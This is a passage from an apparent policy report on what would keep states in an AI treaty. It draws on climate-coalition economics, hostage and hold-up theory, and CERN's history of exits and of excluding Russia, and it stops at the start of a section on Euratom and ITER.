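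A treaty could avoid the problem by separating the people who judge a breach from the people who profit from it. Shastitko (2022), in *Credible Commitments in Contract Relations*, points out that the party receiving the promise need not be the one that would acquire the hostage. Forfeited chips could go to a neutral research body, for example, so that the host would gain nothing by finding a breach. This only helps if the host actually hands over the chips. Shastitko also warns that a party may pretend to need a more valuable hostage than it does, hoping to get one it could use itself, so members should probably be suspicious of a host that will accept only the newest chips.

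Two rivals could host each other's clusters, but that could easily fail to solve the problem. Suppose each places chips worth 20 in the other's country. A state that leaves loses its own 20 but can seize the other's 20, so it loses nothing if the chips are equally useful to both. The exchange would deter a state from leaving only if each owner could remotely disable its own chips, so that the leaver couldn't use the ones it seized. The split weights in Forethought's proposal are better in this respect, since one founder's part is useless without the others.

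Williamson describes another arrangement, in which each side keeps its own hostage. Two companies agree to supply each other for years, and each builds extra capacity to do it. If the deal ends, each still owns its plant but has no customer for the extra output. Chip-making countries could depend on each other in the same way, for instance if one expanded its memory production to supply another's AI chip factories. Neither could seize the other's hostage, but a state that expected to use the idle capacity for its own AI programme would lose little by leaving.

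Making the hostage useless to everyone else also has a drawback, because the remaining members get no compensation when a state leaves. Raub finds that compensation becomes important when things are likely to go wrong for reasons nobody controls, and reports experiments in which it strongly increased trust and cooperation. Destroying a valuable asset is also wasteful. *Coercive Creditor Remedies*, a law article, describes regulators' similar fear that some penalties on consumer loans hurt borrowers far more than they help lenders. Treaty drafters can't avoid this tension entirely, because the gap between what the leaver loses and what the others gain also discourages the others from acting dishonestly.

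### The risk of hold-up

Some states may decide not to depend on the shared benefits because they fear that whoever controls access will use it to extract concessions. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, calls this a political *hold-up* problem, in which the fear of such demands prevents an otherwise worthwhile investment. For example, a government might refuse to move its universities onto a cluster in the United States because the US government could later demand its support in a trade dispute.

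Domestic law gives people some protection against this. *Contractual Holdup* (Shavell, 2007) discusses the doctrines of duress, bad faith and unconscionability, along with price controls on services such as towing, where the customer may have little choice. A small state that depends on a great power's computers has no comparable protection it can count on.

The risk of hold-up also weakens the deterrent directly, because a member has less reason to stay if the host might cut it off anyway. The deterrent depends on how much more likely the member is to lose the benefits by leaving than by staying. In the earlier example, a 60 per cent chance of a cut-off after leaving gave a deterrent of 18. If the member also expected a 20 per cent chance of losing the benefits while keeping all its promises, the difference would be 40 percentage points and the deterrent would be 0.4 × 30 = 12.

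Carnegie's results suggest that an international institution can reduce hold-up. Joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most reason to fear each other's demands. Membership also increased fixed capital investment and trade in goods that rely heavily on contracts. If the same were true of AI, clear rules against arbitrary cut-offs would help rivals such as the United States and China most. But Carnegie attributes these effects to the WTO's role in enforcing agreements. An AI council whose strongest member could veto any finding against itself would protect weaker partners much less.

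### Preparing for a cut-off

States can also respond to the threat by building substitutes in advance. In the worked example, a state that cut its replacement time from three years to one would reduce the deterrent from 18 to 6. If it was planning to leave, it would be willing to spend up to 12 on this preparation. A state that wanted to stay but feared hold-up might do the same, and leaving would then be easier if it changed its mind.

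Smith studied this kind of anticipation in American embargoes against the Soviet bloc. Soviet trade statistics from the 1970s seem to show a deliberate attempt to rely less on Western technology, but no similar attempt to cut grain imports. Smith suggests this may be because Soviet planners expected Washington to use trade as a weapon and felt more exposed in technology. A 1983 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Smith quotes, found few examples of Western technology that the Soviet Union couldn't have produced itself, though it would have taken longer. So the embargo could mainly impose delay, which is also what B measures.

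Companies can prepare too. In Smith's model, a firm can export to a foreign market or build a plant there, and an embargo stops only the exports. Suppose the firm would earn 10 by exporting and 8 from a plant abroad. It would normally export, but once it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of an embargo that would wipe out its export profits, it does better to build the plant, leaving no exports for an embargo to stop. Even if the firm keeps exporting, a local competitor may enter the market after the embargo begins. An AI company that feared a cut-off might similarly build data centres in its customers' countries, where those governments could take control of them.

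Smith concludes that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes. That is awkward for a treaty, because a forfeiture clause announces the cut-off years in advance. But a clause is also more predictable than a sudden embargo. If members trust it to apply only to states that leave, those that intend to stay have little reason to spend money on substitutes, although those that intend to leave will still prepare.

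This evidence has limits. Smith's model has only one exporter and one possible local rival, and assumes that a government can't control its companies' foreign plants. Winters doubts that firms would always prefer to build abroad, since a hostile government might nationalise the plant. Advanced AI chips may also be harder to replace than the technology in Smith's cases, because they depend on so few suppliers. And if inspectors could enforce it, a treaty limit on how many chips members may own would stop a member from openly building a replacement cluster before it left.

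Soviet behaviour in the 1970s also suggests that an explicit threat can provoke a state that would have accepted a quiet understanding. The Soviet Union allowed more Jewish emigration while trade with the United States was improving. When Congress made emigration a formal condition for normal trade terms, Moscow complained of interference in its internal affairs and withdrew from the trade agreement. Winters thinks the public demand made complying a national humiliation. A forfeiture clause that applied equally to all members, and that they had all signed before any dispute began, would probably cause less offence than a condition aimed at one country.

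## Coalition models in which shared research is the reward

Since the 1990s, climate economists have modelled a bargain much like the one proposed for AI. States that cut their greenhouse gas emissions share research with each other, and states that refuse don't get it. Economists call this *issue linkage*, which means joining an agreement that states are tempted to abandon with one whose benefits they want to keep.

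States are tempted to leave because a stable climate benefits every state, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Suppose ten identical states can each cut emissions at a cost of 4, and each state's cut is worth 1 to every state. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, compared with 0 if none do. But a state that stops cutting while the other nine continue gets 9, so it leaves. Economists call this *free-riding*.

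Now suppose the ten states also share research worth 4 to each. If they can keep the research from outsiders, staying brings 10 and leaving still brings 9, so nobody leaves. If the research leaks, leaving brings 13. The reward therefore has to be *excludable*, meaning that members can keep outsiders from benefiting from it.

### Testing whether a coalition is stable

The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco developed this idea in the 1990s. Their 1995 paper, *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, models an environmental agreement that every state gains from but wants to leave, and stabilises it by linking it to an agreement on joint research.

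Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out the tests that most later models use. A coalition is *profitable* if every member does better than it would with no cooperation between states. It is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Without a linked benefit, stable climate coalitions are usually small.

In this model, members that share research can produce goods more cheaply than outsiders. A state that leaves saves the cost of cutting emissions but loses this competitive advantage. But the advantage shrinks as more countries share the technology, and each new partner adds less to the research. Members may therefore turn away countries that want to join. An AI treaty could have the same problem if its members valued their lead over outsiders more than bringing those outsiders under the treaty's limits.

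### Bringing the United States back to Kyoto

In March 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for industrialised countries. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by offering joint research and threatening to withhold it. The case resembles a threat against a leading AI state because the United States was itself a major source of the research.

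Their model divides the world into six regions: the United States, the EU, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. Each region chooses how much to invest and how much to spend on research. Regions without a Kyoto target also choose how far to cut emissions. Research builds up a stock of knowledge, which raises output and can lower emissions per unit of output. Some of this knowledge reaches every region, but regions that cooperate on research get an extra share. The size of that extra share, β, was unknown, so Buchner and colleagues tried six values from 0.1 to 1.5.

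The EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union always meet their Kyoto targets in the model, while China and the rest of the world act alone. Buchner and colleagues also left out international trade in emission permits. This omission favoured the threat, because trade would have made the targets cheaper to meet and reduced the United States' need for new technology.

The table shows payoffs up to 2050 at β = 0.66, the lowest value tested at which the United States gains from the full bargain. Payoffs are total consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

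| Situation | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The US doesn't meet its target, and nobody shares research (the position in 2002) | 22.526 | 27.856 |
| All four regions meet their targets and share research | 22.543 | 27.986 |
| The US doesn't meet its target, but the others share research with it anyway | 22.637 | 27.976 |
| The US doesn't meet its target, and the others share research without it | 22.364 | 27.931 |

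The full bargain makes the United States less than 0.1 per cent better off than it was in 2002. But it has a much stronger reason to accept if the others would otherwise do joint research without it, since it gets 22.543 inside the group and 22.364 outside. A credible threat of exclusion would therefore persuade it to join. The United States prefers the full bargain to exclusion at every value of β from 0.2 upwards.

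But the United States should not believe the EU's threat to withhold research, because once the United States has refused to cut its emissions, the EU's payoff is 27.976 if it shares research anyway and 27.931 if it doesn't. The United States can foresee this, so it refuses to cut emissions, receives the research and gets its best outcome.

Exclusion is credible only if the EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union all prefer it at that point. Over the period to 2050, no value of β led all three to prefer it. Over the period to 2010, all three preferred it when β was 0.20 or 0.66, but at 0.20 the United States wouldn't have gained from the bargain. Buchner and colleagues conclude that the threat of exclusion was unlikely to bring the United States back.

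The numbers behind this conclusion seem unreliable. As β rises from 0.20 to 0.33 and then to 0.66, Japan's payoff to 2010 from shutting out the United States falls from 6.438 to 6.189 and then climbs back to 6.436. It's hard to see why more shared knowledge would first reduce Japan's consumption by 4 per cent and then restore it. When the United States takes part in the research, Japan's payoff rises smoothly with β. The jumps may come from problems in solving the model, and they are far larger than most of the differences that decide whether the threat is credible. The paper also prints two different payoffs for Japan in the same situation at β = 0.66. If one of them is right, Japan would prefer to exclude the United States over the period to 2050, although the EU still wouldn't.

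Buchner and colleagues explain their result by saying that the other regions benefit more from joint research than the United States does, and so lose more when it stops. Their own figures at β = 0.66 don't support this. Compared with sharing research anyway, exclusion lowers US consumption by about 1.2 per cent and EU consumption by about 0.16 per cent. The threat to exclude the United States fails in this case because carrying it out would leave the EU worse off and could no longer change what the United States does. This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures, so the result is still worth taking seriously.

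They also tested a deal with no emissions targets, in which the four industrialised regions shared only research. It was profitable and stable for β of 0.2 or more. But global emissions were about 13 per cent higher in 2010, and nearly 50 per cent higher in 2050, than when the EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union met their targets. Dropping those targets accounts for much of the increase, but the shared research also raised economic output by more than it cut emissions per unit of output. Rewards in an AI treaty carry a similar risk. If members kept sharing computing power and frontier models with a state that had rejected the limits, they would help it do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

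### Models that reach other results

In *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000) had already questioned whether such threats were credible. In their model, countries learn to cut emissions more cheaply with practice, and a coalition can refuse to share what it has learned with a country that leaves. This hurts the country, but it can respond by withholding its own technology, which hurts the coalition. The coalition loses less when the departing country is small, so the threat is more credible against a small state than a large one.

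The threat was also extremely weak. In Tol and colleagues' base case, a small country gained about 1,000 times more from free-riding than it lost by being cut off. Even with the assumptions most favourable to the threat, the gain was about 30 times the loss. The technology was useful only for cutting emissions, so a country that didn't care about climate change had no use for it. When they added side benefits from cutting emissions, such as cleaner air, the loss rose to about 17 per cent of the gain, or 57 per cent if those benefits were unrealistically large.

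In *Research Cooperation and International Standards in a Model of Coalition Stability*, Lessmann and Edenhofer (2008) compared sharing research that makes economies more productive with sharing research that makes emissions cheaper to cut. Productivity research benefited only coalition members, while research on cutting emissions also benefited outsiders, because members then emitted less and this reduced climate damage everywhere. Either kind could bring every state into the coalition if members gained enough from sharing, but productivity research was the stronger incentive.

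The published version, *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability* (Lessmann and Edenhofer, 2011), adds that excluding outsiders is credible only for productivity research. This result is much more encouraging than Buchner and colleagues'. One likely reason is that the 2008 version doesn't distinguish between types of region, so no outsider is as valuable a research partner as the United States.

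Other models fall in between. Nagashima and Dellink (2007), in *Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, found that technology sharing helped to stabilise agreements between two regions but couldn't overcome free-riding in larger groups, however they modelled the sharing. The two-region result may not carry over to an AI treaty that starts with the United States and China, because a region that leaves in their model saves the cost of cutting emissions, while a state that leaves an AI treaty might be trying to overtake its partner.

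Eichner and Kollenbach also found, in *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, that joint research and technology transfers could enlarge a stable coalition. But when they fitted the model to real data, the coalition was still quite small under a contract covering everything the countries decide. *Climate clubs and the macro-economic benefits of international cooperation on climate policy* (2019) reports more favourable results for a package that combines faster spread of technology with cheap finance.

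The predicted coalition size also depends on how stability is tested. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg replaced the usual test with one of whether a treaty would survive renegotiation, and found that much larger coalitions could last. These models fairly consistently imply that an exclusive benefit gives states some reason to stay. Their predictions differ on how many states it can hold, and depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested for AI.

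### The problem with withholding safety research

Safety research is more like research on cutting emissions than research on productivity, because an accident with a leaver's AI could harm the members too.

Suppose members think there is a 5 per cent chance that a departing state's AI will cause an accident, with losses to them of 1,000. Sharing their safety findings with that state would reduce the chance to 3 per cent. Withholding the findings would therefore add 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to the members' own expected losses. They might threaten to withhold them when the state was deciding whether to leave. Once it had left, they would be better off sharing, and the state could predict that they would.

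The threat is also likely to have little effect on the state it targets. In Tol and colleagues' model, countries that don't worry about climate change don't care about losing the technology for dealing with it. A government willing to leave an AI treaty and race ahead probably thinks the dangers are exaggerated or that it can handle them, so it would not give up much for access to other countries' safety research.

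One reply is that members could cut off the leaver's computing time and model access but keep publishing their safety findings. Lessmann and Edenhofer's distinction supports this. Capability, like productivity, mainly benefits whoever has it, so members can credibly withhold it. Withholding safety research would hurt members too, so few governments would believe a threat to do so, and members would lose little by giving up that threat.

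This division is reasonable in principle but will be hard to apply, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. For instance, techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. If the findings in the example above also helped the leaver catch up, and members lost 30 as a result, members would lose more by sharing than by withholding. Members would have to judge each finding separately, and they would probably disagree about many of them.

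Cutting off a departing country's access to AI capabilities also makes some safety work impossible. Its researchers could still read about a test for dangerous behaviour, but they couldn't run it on the members' newest models. Members could let them use those models under supervision, for safety tests only, but the country would then keep some of the access it was supposed to lose, and members would need to make sure that nobody used it for other purposes.

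Open safety research could also make leaving more attractive, because a state that leaves can race ahead with less risk of an accident. If an accident would also reduce the leaver's payoff by 200, the same reduction of two percentage points would add 4 to its exit gain. The leaver might also use the extra safety to take bigger risks, which would give the members less protection than they expected.

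*Luring others into climate action* describes a similar trade-off in a game about climate agreements. About 40 per cent fewer countries join an agreement that shares its clean technology with outsiders than one that does not. But access to the technology later leads outsiders to act too, and when its returns are modest, every country is better off with sharing. Safety research is probably better suited to this kind of sharing than computing power, as long as outsiders use the research. For the most dangerous AI systems, members might reasonably prefer a smaller treaty and better-informed outsiders to a slightly larger treaty with secret safety findings.

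### What changes when the subject is AI

These models help us check whether a threat makes sense by showing who would want to carry it out, who would suffer and which assumptions change the answer. We can't use them to estimate how likely the United States would be to stay in an AI treaty, because none of them includes AI or the chance for a state to win a lasting strategic lead.

A climate free-rider usually wants the others to keep cutting emissions, so the standard stability test assumes that when one state leaves, the rest stay in. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the other might well drop its own limits too. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that if every departure destroys the whole coalition, any agreement that is better for its members than no agreement is also stable. That would help an AI treaty, but it assumes that the first state to leave gets no head start. A state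 with a secret training run ready to start might expect to win the race that followed.

Buchner and colleagues' model also leaves out power and reputation. Its governments care only about their own consumption, so the EU won't accept a loss of 0.16 per cent to punish the United States. Real governments pay more than that for security, and they might accept the loss to discourage other states from leaving. They can also be more reluctant to shut out a partner than the model implies, because scientists and allied governments may object, as some did when the EU excluded Switzerland from its research programmes.

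A threat to exclude a state that leaves should be more credible for pooled compute than for shared research, because members can use the computing time they take back but gain almost nothing by withholding research. But if the United States supplied the chips and then left, the other members would be in much the same position as the EU in the Kyoto study.

A treaty could make exclusion easier to carry out by making it the default. Tol and colleagues argue that the coalition should cut off a leaver automatically, since it won't want to do so when the time comes. For example, access to an AI cluster could expire every few months unless all the members voted to renew it. One member could then block renewal, even if the others preferred to let the leaver stay connected. But the members could agree to change the rule, and companies that own the models might lobby them to do so. Tol and colleagues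 noted a similar difficulty with climate technology, where companies rather than governments hold the patents.

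## Leaving CERN: Spain, Austria's reversal and the end of cooperation with Russia

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets states share machines that few could afford alone, much as a pooled AI cluster would. The climate models had to assume how governments would behave when shared research was at stake, but some governments have faced that choice at CERN. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain at the end of 1968, the only members to do so since the laboratory opened in 1954. Britain considered leaving in the 1980s, and Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave, then changed its mind. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which had never been a member.

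### What members pay for

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's contribution on its national income. In 2023, members paid 1,175 million Swiss francs (CHF) towards a budget of CHF 1,395 million (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023, *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*). Spain's share was CHF 85.3 million. Each member has one vote in the governing Council, however much it pays.

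Much of what CERN produces is available without membership. The Convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so a state can't lose those by leaving. Scientists from non-member countries also work on its experiments. Members get a vote and better access to staff jobs and industrial contracts. Central European Times (2024) listed these as Estonia's gains when it moved from associate to full member. Lithuania, an associate since 2018, applied for full membership in September 2026, when CERN had 25 members and 11 associates. tv3.lt's *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį* (2026) reports that Lithuania's ministers hoped for more openings for researchers and companies.

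A member can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following calendar year, so the notice period is between one and two years. The Convention has no provision on refunds. If CERN dissolved, only the states that were still members would share any surplus.

The lack of refunds matters because members pay for an accelerator long before they can use it. The theory of commitment suggests that this prepayment should give them more to lose by leaving. The effect should be strongest just before a new machine starts, when members have paid most of the cost and received almost none of the results, and weakest before construction begins.

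Under the Convention, a member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, although the Council can make an exception if the reasons are beyond the member's control. A two-thirds majority of all members can also end a state's membership if it fails to meet its obligations.

### Spain leaves and comes back

Yugoslavia, one of CERN's twelve founders, left for financial reasons, according to LHC Closer's *CERN Timeline*, and never rejoined. The current Convention bars members from giving notice of withdrawal during the Convention's first seven years, which ended in September 1961. Under that rule Yugoslavia could not have left before the end of 1962, so the other members apparently let it leave early.

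Spain joined in January 1961 and soon found the cost difficult. Its full contribution was about CHF 3 million a year, or 4.21 per cent of the budget. The Council reduced this by 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966. Spain then asked for a 35 per cent reduction from 1967 onwards. CERN's finance committee refused, but the Council granted another 20 per cent reduction and kept the contribution at the same level for 1968. That summer Spain asked to pay half for the next five years and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year.

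Even then, Spain asked CERN to suspend its notice while it looked for a way to stay, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. On 2 June 1969 Spain wrote that it had found none, and its withdrawal took effect retroactively from 31 December 1968. Under the Convention's notice rule, Spain would have remained a member for another year.

For most of this period the threats to leave came from Spain. They won it five years of reduced fees, because its partners preferred a smaller contribution to none. A member of an AI treaty could use the same threat to seek a higher training limit or fewer inspections.

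Spain said it could no longer afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). Spain had also offered to host the accelerator at El Escorial, near Madrid, but didn't make the shortlist. Aguilar-Benitez describes this as a major upset, but suspects it was partly an excuse for leaving. Spain left before most of the bills for the new machine came due. It also had little to lose, because it had no experimental facilities of its own and only modest activity in the field.

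The withdrawal was a serious loss for the few people who did work in the field. Spain's nuclear energy board had hired Antonio Lloret in 1966 to build an experimental group and train students at CERN. Lloret and two colleagues left the board after Spain withdrew. Some of the Spanish doctoral students at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories instead of coming home. The group that remained in Madrid was mostly doctoral students.

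But this group continued to analyse data from CERN's bubble chambers, detectors in which particles leave visible tracks in a liquid. A team at CERN led by Lucien Montanet helped them, and Aguilar-Benitez considers this support vital to the group's survival. In 1973, more than four years after Spain left, a committee approved an experiment for the group in CERN's two-metre bubble chamber.

Spanish physicists kept some of the most useful access after their government stopped paying. Montanet's team had no obvious reason to punish them for a decision made in Madrid. Researchers in an AI treaty's member countries would probably feel the same about colleagues in a country that had left, and might keep sharing data and advice with them informally. Computing time would be harder to share this way, because a cluster's operator can see who is using it.

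Spain's physicists began planning a return in 1981, and the government applied in February 1982. The Council agreed in June, on generous terms. Spain would pay between 30 and 83 per cent of its normal contribution over a six-year transition. CERN also expected its budget to stay flat after inflation for the next four years, so Spain no longer faced the rising costs it had complained about. Spain rejoined in January 1983. CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls the return the "renaissance" of high-energy physics in the country, which suggests that the years outside had damaged the field there.

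Leaving is less risky for a state that expects to return at a discount. CERN's members could have discouraged others from leaving by demanding the full fee from Spain or refusing to take it back. Unsurprisingly, they didn't, since that would have meant giving up the new income. The members of an AI treaty would have even more reason to be lenient, because readmitting a state would put its AI development back under the treaty's limits.

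CERN was also lenient when Spain later fell behind on its payments. After delays in 1992 and 1993, the Council let Spain pay less for several years and make up the difference later. In November 2012 CERN's Director-General, Rolf Heuer, said that Spain owed CHF 137 million. At Spain's 2023 rate that is about nineteen months of contributions, which would not be enough for it to lose its vote. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that Spain is "not the most reliable partner", but it is still a member. CERN can be patient because a late payment costs the other members only money, which they usually get in the end, whereas an AI treaty couldn't treat a forbidden training run as a debt to settle later.

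### Austria's eleven days

On 7 May 2009, Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN after fifty years. Membership cost €20 million a year, 70 per cent of Austria's budget for taking part in international institutes. Hahn wanted to spend the money on other European projects, as *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009) reports.

Physics World put the fee at only about 0.5 per cent of Austria's whole science budget, which it noted had grown by 15 per cent that year. By those figures, the increase was roughly €500 million, or 25 times the fee. But the fee came out of the smaller budget for international research, where it left Hahn little room for any other partnership. A membership benefit can seem more or less worth its price depending on which part of a government pays for it.

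Physicists objected immediately. More than 1,500 people soon signed an online petition, and academics elsewhere in Europe joined the protest, as Corbyn (2009) reported in *Physicists collide with Austria over Cern pullout*. The physicist Daniel Grumiller pointed out in an open letter that 173 Austrian scientists were working at CERN. Vienna's Institute of High Energy Physics named two benefits at risk. One was MedAustron, a planned cancer treatment centre that depended on CERN's help. The other was the first results from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, which Austria had helped pay for and which was due to start within months.

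Hahn seems to have expected Austria to keep some ties with CERN after leaving, since he still hoped to send doctoral students there on scholarships. That hope was fairly reasonable, given what happened to Spain's physicists.

On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, stopped the plan. Withdrawal required the cabinet's unanimous approval, and Faymann said the ministers of his Social Democratic party would not vote for it. Hahn conceded that "if an agreement can't be reached, things stay as they are," according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal*.

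This is the best example at CERN of a government deciding not to leave after people pointed out what the country would lose. It also suggests that users of a shared facility can organise quickly, even with little experience of political campaigns, which gives some support to the idea that laboratories using a shared AI cluster might defend a treaty at home.

It is less clear that the lost benefits changed Faymann's mind. He said he didn't want to damage Austria's reputation as a reliable partner. MedAustron and tensions within the governing coalition may also have played a part, according to TFW's *News & Views item* (2009), which relays reporting by ScienceInsider. Hahn had not consulted Faymann before the announcement, so Faymann may have had political reasons for overruling him. The unanimity rule also helped a great deal because it let one party block the exit, an obstacle that a president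 who could withdraw from a treaty alone would not face.

Austria also had little to gain by leaving. It would have saved €20 million a year but become no safer or more powerful, since the Convention bars CERN from military work. Losing a cancer centre's technical partner and some scientific prestige can outweigh a sum like that. A government that expected leaving an AI treaty to give it a lead over its rivals would weigh the same kinds of loss against a much larger gain.

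### Britain's review, and the exits nobody hears about

Britain came close enough to leaving CERN to worry its own diplomats. In March 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government set up a committee under the chemist John Kendrew to examine British spending on particle physics and consider moving some or all of the money to other sciences. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, had warned Thatcher beforehand that other countries would see a review as the first step to withdrawal. He also feared that it would suggest a weak commitment to European collaboration. Britain's mission in Geneva predicted a similar reaction from CERN in a telegram. Another minister, Rees, argued in *Proposed Review of High Energy Particle Physics* that a review would have little point if it ruled out radical options.

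Kendrew's committee recommended in June 1985 that Britain keep its commitments until CERN had finished its next accelerator in 1989, and stay after that only if membership became much cheaper. The committee judged that a 25 per cent cut was possible without fundamental damage to CERN. According to Physics Today (1985), Kendrew said the real lesson was that Britain's science budget was too small.

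An international panel, set up at Britain's urging, then examined CERN's finances. In its interim findings, the panel severely criticised CERN's management but identified no savings that would persuade Britain to stay, as Turney reported in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. Britain stayed anyway, and its research funding agency is now trying to get a better industrial return from the subscription.

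Like Spain, Britain used the possibility of leaving to press for a lower bill. But in Britain's case, Howe worried about how leaving would look to other European governments. If that worry helped keep Britain in, it stayed partly to protect its wider relationships, and the prospect of losing access to an accelerator explains less of its decision. States might likewise stay in an AI treaty to protect their alliances, whether or not it gave them computing time.

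Howe's warning is public only because the British government released the file in January 2014, about thirty years later. Austria's case became public because a minister announced the exit before securing the votes for it. Other governments may have considered leaving and dropped the idea without any public record.

Many states have probably never wished to leave CERN, because the fee is small for most governments and membership doesn't stop them from doing anything they want to do. The small number of exits, two in seventy years, therefore doesn't show that CERN's benefits are enough to keep a state that wants to leave. An AI treaty would restrict its members far more.

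### Ending cooperation with Russia

Russia was excluded from CERN rather than withdrawing. CERN cooperated formally with the Soviet Union from 1967 and with Russia from 1993. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was an observer at the CERN Council, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN. The Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) and CERN (2023) describe most of the steps that followed.

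| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | The Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations |
| 25 March 2022 | It suspends joint committees and bars new scientists from Russian and Belarusian institutes |
| 16 June 2022 | It announces that it intends to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expire |
| 15 December 2023 | It confirms that decision |
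| 27 June 2024 | The agreement with Belarus ends |
| 30 November 2024 | The agreement with Russia ends |

The full cut-off came 33 months after the invasion. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. The Council let the Russian agreement run out instead of ending it early. When it voted in December 2023, six of its 23 members reportedly abstained: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. If the rest voted in favour, the decision had 17 votes.

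In September 2024, CERN's spokesman said just under 500 scientists would have to stop. The earlier figure of 1,000 included several hundred from an international institute that CERN treated separately, so the two aren't directly comparable. About 90 scientists found jobs at European or American institutions and could stay, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

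CERN's rule depended on a scientist's employer, so a Russian citizen working for a German university could carry on. CERN's staff helped affected scientists find new employers, giving priority to those who couldn't safely go home and those whose skills the experiments needed. An AI treaty could copy this rule, which would let members cut off a state's institutions without punishing every researcher from that country. It would also give some of the best researchers a reason to move, and the excluded state would lose more expertise as more of them left.

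Excluding Russia cost CERN and its partners money too. They had to replace CHF 2.3 million a year that Russia would have paid for running experiments, and another CHF 50 million, spread over time, in equipment for upgrades. These sums are about 0.2 per cent and 3.6 per cent of CERN's 2023 budget. CERN also had to replace people who knew how to operate particular detectors. Its research director, Joachim Mnich, thought colleagues had acquired the necessary knowledge in most cases, but that some science might suffer.

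The members were therefore willing to bear a modest loss to exclude a partner, unlike the governments in the Kyoto model. But they were responding to an invasion, and CERN could manage without Russia's contribution. The long delay also gave the experiments time to train replacements. Members of an AI treaty might need to act much faster against a state about to start a dangerous training run, and they would find the United States much harder to replace than Russia was for CERN.

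Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politicised and unacceptable, but some powerful Russians welcomed it. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, an associate of Vladimir Putin who runs the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre, said that getting its specialists back was basically a "gift". In February 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told the news agency RIA Novosti that a programme to employ physicists returning from CERN would start that year. He expected them to help with large Russian projects, including a new synchrotron near Novosibirsk and a collider at Dubna, near Moscow.

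These officials had a strong incentive to present the loss as a gain, so statistics on Russian science are a better guide to the damage. But although physicists in Russia who had spent years on CERN experiments clearly minded the loss, Kovalchuk wanted them home, and he advised Putin directly.

### Why CERN kept its link with Dubna

CERN still has an agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which it has worked with since 1957. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia, according to figures that Physics Today cites.

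Ukraine's representative on the CERN Council, Borys Grynyov, warned that the link with JINR gave Russian spies a back door to new science. Other critics pointed to JINR's work with Russian institutes under Western sanctions. Supporters wanted to keep a channel open to Russian scientists. In Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, a Hungarian member of the Council said CERN was simply continuing a collaboration that worked well.

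In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members reportedly voted to end the agreement, but ending it required a two-thirds majority. That meant 16 votes if the rule counted every member, as the Convention requires for decisions on cooperating with other organisations, and an abstention would then have had the same effect as a vote against. Swissinfo found that many countries abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement. The 13 votes would have been enough if the rule had required only a simple majority of those voting.

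The result also depended on whether the Council was voting to end the agreement or to continue it. If the agreement had needed a two-thirds majority to continue, it would have lapsed, because at most ten members could have supported it. Abstentions by a few hesitant allies could likewise protect a state that left an AI treaty, unless the state's access expired by default.

The restrictions CERN placed on JINR in March 2022 still apply, so JINR can't start new projects with CERN, and only scientists who were already involved can take part. On the Russian side, Kovalchuk forbade staff at the Kurchatov Institute and the institutes under it from using a JINR affiliation to stay at CERN.

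Little seems to have changed since. The agreement was due to expire in January 2025 and renews for five years at a time, so it should now run until January 2030. The published summary of the Council's June 2026 meeting, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (CERN Council, 2026), lists no item on Russia or JINR. ZN.UA's *A Quiet Rehabilitation*, a critical Ukrainian account, reports that JINR has been more visible outside CERN, signing up as a "platinum sponsor" of the field's main international conference, which Brazil was to host in July 2026. CERN's members could keep new JINR scientists out of their own laboratory but could not decide who else worked with them.

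## Euratom and ITER: dividing joint assets when a state leaves

When Spain left CERN, nobody disputed that the organisation would keep the accelerators, since it owned them and they stood near Geneva. Leaving is more complicated when a joint machine is in the departing state or when that state is still building part of it. When Britain left Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, it was hosting a shared fusion machine in Oxfordshire. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, each of the seven partners supplies parts that the others are waiting for.

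### Replacing Euratom's nuclear services

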